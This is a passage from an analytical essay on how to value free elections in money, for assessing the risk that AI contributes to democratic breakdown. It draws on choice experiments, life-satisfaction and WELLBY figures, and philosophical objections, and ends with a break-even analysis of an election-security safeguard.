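Both results can be true, because the stakes in the two experiments were very different. Adserà and colleagues asked people about losing free elections altogether. Graham and Svolik deliberately used small violations of the kind that occur in American states, and a state legislator can't end democracy alone. Voters may also expect the courts to block the worst proposals, or think the other party is a greater danger.

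Suppose an American values free elections at 7,500 dollars a month and believes that electing an undemocratic candidate raises the chance of losing them by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is 7.50 dollars a month, so a tax cut worth 20 dollars a month is enough to win that person's vote. After a hundred such choices, the chance of losing free elections has risen by 10 percentage points and the expected loss is 750 dollars a month, although no single choice put more than 7.50 dollars a month at stake.

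Adserà and colleagues were more hopeful in 2023. They argued that because most people refuse to live without free elections, leaders should find it hard to dismantle democracy without losing their voters. That would follow if voters could see the whole loss in advance, but a leader who weakens institutions one step at a time never asks them to approve all of it.

The monetary value of democracy estimated from the choice experiments is more relevant to a complete breakdown. Voters' behaviour is better evidence of whether they would stop AI from contributing to one. Measuring harm by what voters tolerate would make each step towards breakdown look almost harmless.

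### Life satisfaction and Swiss referendums

In life satisfaction surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, usually from 0 to 10. Researchers then compare the ratings of people who live under different institutions, so respondents don't have to put a price on democracy.

Switzerland is well suited to studying how democracy relates to life satisfaction because its 26 cantons share a national government but give their citizens different powers to propose laws and force referendums. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer scored these powers from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with how about 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life. For each extra point, the share of people who gave the highest possible rating was 2.8 percentage points larger, about the same as the difference between the lowest income band and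 the next one up.

Comparing the two effects turns a political right into an amount of income. A simple version of the calculation assumes that

satisfaction = *a* × *R* + *b* × log *Y* + other influences

where *R* is the score for political rights and *Y* is income. If the score falls by one point, income would have to be multiplied by *e*^(*a*/*b*) to keep satisfaction the same. For example, if *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, the multiplier is *e*^0.2, or 1.22, so one point of rights is worth 22 percent of income. If *b* were only 0.25, the same right would be worth 49 percent.

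As in the choice experiments, a small estimated effect of income produces a large price. Surveys probably understate the effect of income, partly because people report their incomes inaccurately. Studies of lottery winners, whose extra income came by chance, tend to find larger effects than ordinary comparisons do.

The Swiss result may not reflect democracy. Geneva, with the weakest direct democracy in the study, is French-speaking, while Basel-Landschaft, with the strongest, is German-speaking, and language groups may differ in how they answer questions about life satisfaction. In 2008 Dorn, Fischer, Kirchgässner and Sousa-Poza analysed newer Swiss data, accounting for cultural differences, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. However, one of Frey and Stutzer's checks supports the view that democracy matters, because foreign residents, who live under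 the same local policies but cannot vote, benefited less than citizens. Even if the link is real, it concerns how often people vote on laws in a secure democracy. Losing free elections could be much worse than dropping a few points on the direct democracy scale.

### A price for one point of satisfaction

The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives life satisfaction a monetary value for use in government decisions. It values one point on the life satisfaction scale for one person for one year, a unit called a WELLBY, at 13,000 pounds in 2019 prices, with a range from 10,000 to 16,000. The low figure comes from the value the Treasury already gave to a year of good health, and the high one from estimates of how much extra income raises satisfaction.

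If democratic erosion lowered the life satisfaction of each of a country's 10 million adults by 0.05 points, the loss would be 500,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £6.5 billion (range £5 billion to £8 billion). An assessor can add this figure to a calculation without asking people how much they would accept to give up their vote.

But surveys could easily miss such a loss. Answers typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the average from a survey of 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.02, and the difference between two such surveys has a standard error of about 0.028. A fall of 0.05 is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance. Unemployment or an epidemic could also move the average by more than 0.05.

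Average life satisfaction can also hide a political divide. When a government takes over the courts, its supporters may become more satisfied with their lives because their side is winning. If 4 million opponents each lose 0.3 points and 6 million supporters each gain 0.2, the average doesn't change, even though the opponents may have lost their legal protection.

### Getting used to it, and hiding it

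People often adapt to a change for the worse, and how quickly they adapt can change the estimated loss twentyfold. Suppose life satisfaction falls by 0.4 points in the year a country loses free elections, and the gap halves every year after that. The total loss is 0.8 WELLBYs per person, or £10,400. If the gap stayed at 0.4 for forty years, the loss would be 16 WELLBYs per person, or £208,000 before discounting.

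Whether adaptation reduces the harm or only the complaints depends on one's view of welfare. If welfare consists of how people feel about their lives, the lower figure is the right one. Amartya Sen rejected this view because people who have long been deprived tend to limit their desires to what seems possible. A woman who has never been allowed to vote may report being content with her life, but this is a poor reason to think she loses nothing.

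Fear also distorts answers. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg studied this in China with list experiments. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive one. If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.7, about 60 percent agreed with the sensitive one. Robinson and Tannenberg found about 25 percentage points more support for the regime when they asked directly than when they used lists.

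This problem could also affect the low value Chinese respondents placed on democracy in the choice experiment. They could have preferred a society for any of its seven features, which gave them some cover. But each description stated whether there were free elections, and a cautious person might have avoided choosing on that basis.

If people answer less honestly as their country becomes less democratic, surveys understate the harm most where it is greatest. An assessor can reduce this problem by using answers from people who were free to speak honestly, although those people may have different values from the people whose harm is being assessed.

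### Refusing a price

Some philosophers think that putting a price on political rights is a mistake, however good the survey. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. Suppose someone compares a society with free elections and an income of 3,000 dollars a month to one without free elections and an income of 9,000, and after careful thought finds neither better. If the two were equally good, adding 100 dollars to the second income should make the second society better. But many people would still find neither better, which means the two were not equal and no exact price would make them equal.

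A critic can reply that the person is merely unsure of their own price, and that 100 dollars is too little to settle the matter. There is some evidence that people can compare very different goods. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a study in which 896 Americans weighed goods including health, income, dignity and rights against each other and gave surprisingly coherent answers. But people will choose when a survey requires them to, so coherent answers can't establish that the goods are interchangeable.

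Other objections hold even if everyone has a price:

- **The deal can't be enforced.** In the experiments, people who give up elections are certain to receive the extra income. A real ruler who no longer faces elections can stop paying.
- **The rights belong to individuals.** In the 2023 study, about a fifth of respondents leaned weakly against democracy. A price averaged over everyone treats their indifference as if it could offset other people's loss of a vote.
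- **Later generations are not asked.** If nobody can reverse the loss, people who aren't yet born lose their elections without receiving any compensation.

Raz's argument is a reason not to treat elections as equal to a sum of money, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on protecting them. A government that pays 10 million dollars for election security and refuses to pay 20 million has set a limit, even if it says elections have no price.

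### A separate scale beside GDP

An assessor can report the expected fall in a democracy index alongside the expected loss of GDP, each in its own units. This avoids having to decide which collapse of institutions is as severe as a loss of 100 billion dollars, as the rubric in the survey of AI experts requires.

Two scales are enough to compare safeguards against the same harm. For example, safeguard A might cost 5 million dollars and prevent an expected fall of 0.004 in the index, while safeguard B costs 12 million and prevents 0.006. A costs 1.25 million dollars for each 0.001 prevented and B costs 2 million, so A prevents more per dollar. If the budget could also pay for protection against cyberattacks, someone would have to decide how much 0.001 on the index is worth to compare the options. The assessor also has to account for population, because a fall of 0.1 in India affects far more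 people than the same fall in Iceland.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) tried a separate scale in its *Human Development Report 1991*. Its Human Freedom Index scored 88 countries on 40 rights and freedoms, using a guide by the human rights writer Charles Humana. A country received one point for each freedom it respected. Sweden and Denmark scored 38, and Iraq scored 0.

Developing countries objected strongly, arguing that the index reflected Western values and relied on one author's judgment. The scores were also for 1985, so they missed the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. In 1992 the UNDP tried again with a Political Freedom Index but didn't publish scores for individual countries, then dropped the idea. Its 2000 report explained that both indices had relied on qualitative judgments instead of quantifiable data, and that readers couldn't understand the reasons for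 a score from the score alone.

V-Dem avoids some of these faults. It uses several experts for each country, publishes the uncertainty in its scores, and shows which component changed. It also answers to a university, whereas the UNDP answers to the governments it graded. A government that scored its own democracy would have the same conflict of interest, so an AI risk assessment should use an index produced outside the government.

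### How large would the unpriced harm have to be?

Break-even analysis calculates how large the unpriced harm would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. People then only have to judge whether the harm is larger or smaller than that figure, which is much easier than naming its exact value. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance for regulators, has recommended this method since 2003 for benefits that regulators can't express in money.

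The worked estimate used a country with a trillion-dollar economy and a safeguard that costs 2 billion dollars. The safeguard removes a quarter of AI's added risk of democratic breakdown, which lowers the probability of breakdown by half a percentage point. It might be a team that checks suspicious recordings during elections, together with rules that require AI companies to help trace them. With a loss of output that rises to 5 percent over twenty years, the safeguard did not seem worth buying.

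That verdict did not include the value of freedom. To add it, we can assume the country has 25 million people with an average income of $40,000.

1. The priced benefit is 0.005 × 354 billion dollars, or 1.77 billion. The shortfall is 0.23 billion.
2. The safeguard prevents only 0.005 of a breakdown on average, so the unpriced harm of a whole breakdown would have to be at least 0.23 / 0.005, or 46 billion dollars.
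3. Spread over 25 million people, that is 1,840 dollars each.
4. Spread over twenty years at a discount rate of 3 percent, it is about 124 dollars a year for each person, or 0.3 percent of income.

So the safeguard is worth buying if living without free elections for a year is at least as bad as losing 124 dollars. Most people would agree that it is at least that bad, and the lowest price in the choice experiments is more than 80 times that amount. The table repeats the calculation for other effects of breakdown on output.

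| Effect of breakdown on output | Priced benefit of the safeguard | Unpriced harm needed, per person per year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rising to 5 percent | $1.77 billion | $124 | 0.3 percent |
| Loss of 1.5 percent from the first year | $1.12 billion | $476 | 1.2 percent |
| No effect | 0 | $1,075 | 2.7 percent |
| Gain rising to 5 percent | −$1.77 billion | $2,030 | 5.1 percent |

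Even if dictatorship raised output by 5 percent, the safeguard would be worth its cost to anyone who values free elections at more than about 5 percent of income. So economists' disagreement about how democracy affects growth matters much less than it did when GDP was the only measure of harm.

The result is far more sensitive to how well the safeguard works. Suppose breakdown has no effect on output. If the safeguard lowers the probability of breakdown by 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the unpriced harm has to be 27 percent of income, about the Chinese price and well below the American one. At 0.005 points, it has to be 269 percent of income, more than the overall price of elections in any country in the two studies. An assessor who can't tell these cases apart should try to measure the safeguard's effect before paying for another survey about the value of democracy.

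Safeguards can also cause unpriced harm. A government that can require companies to trace recordings could use that power against journalists, and Romania's annulled election shows that a response to manipulation can be controversial. If the team lowers the risk of breakdown by 0.5 points but misuse of its powers adds 0.2, the net reduction is 0.3. With no effect on output, the unpriced harm of a breakdown has to be 4.5 percent of income instead of 2.7.
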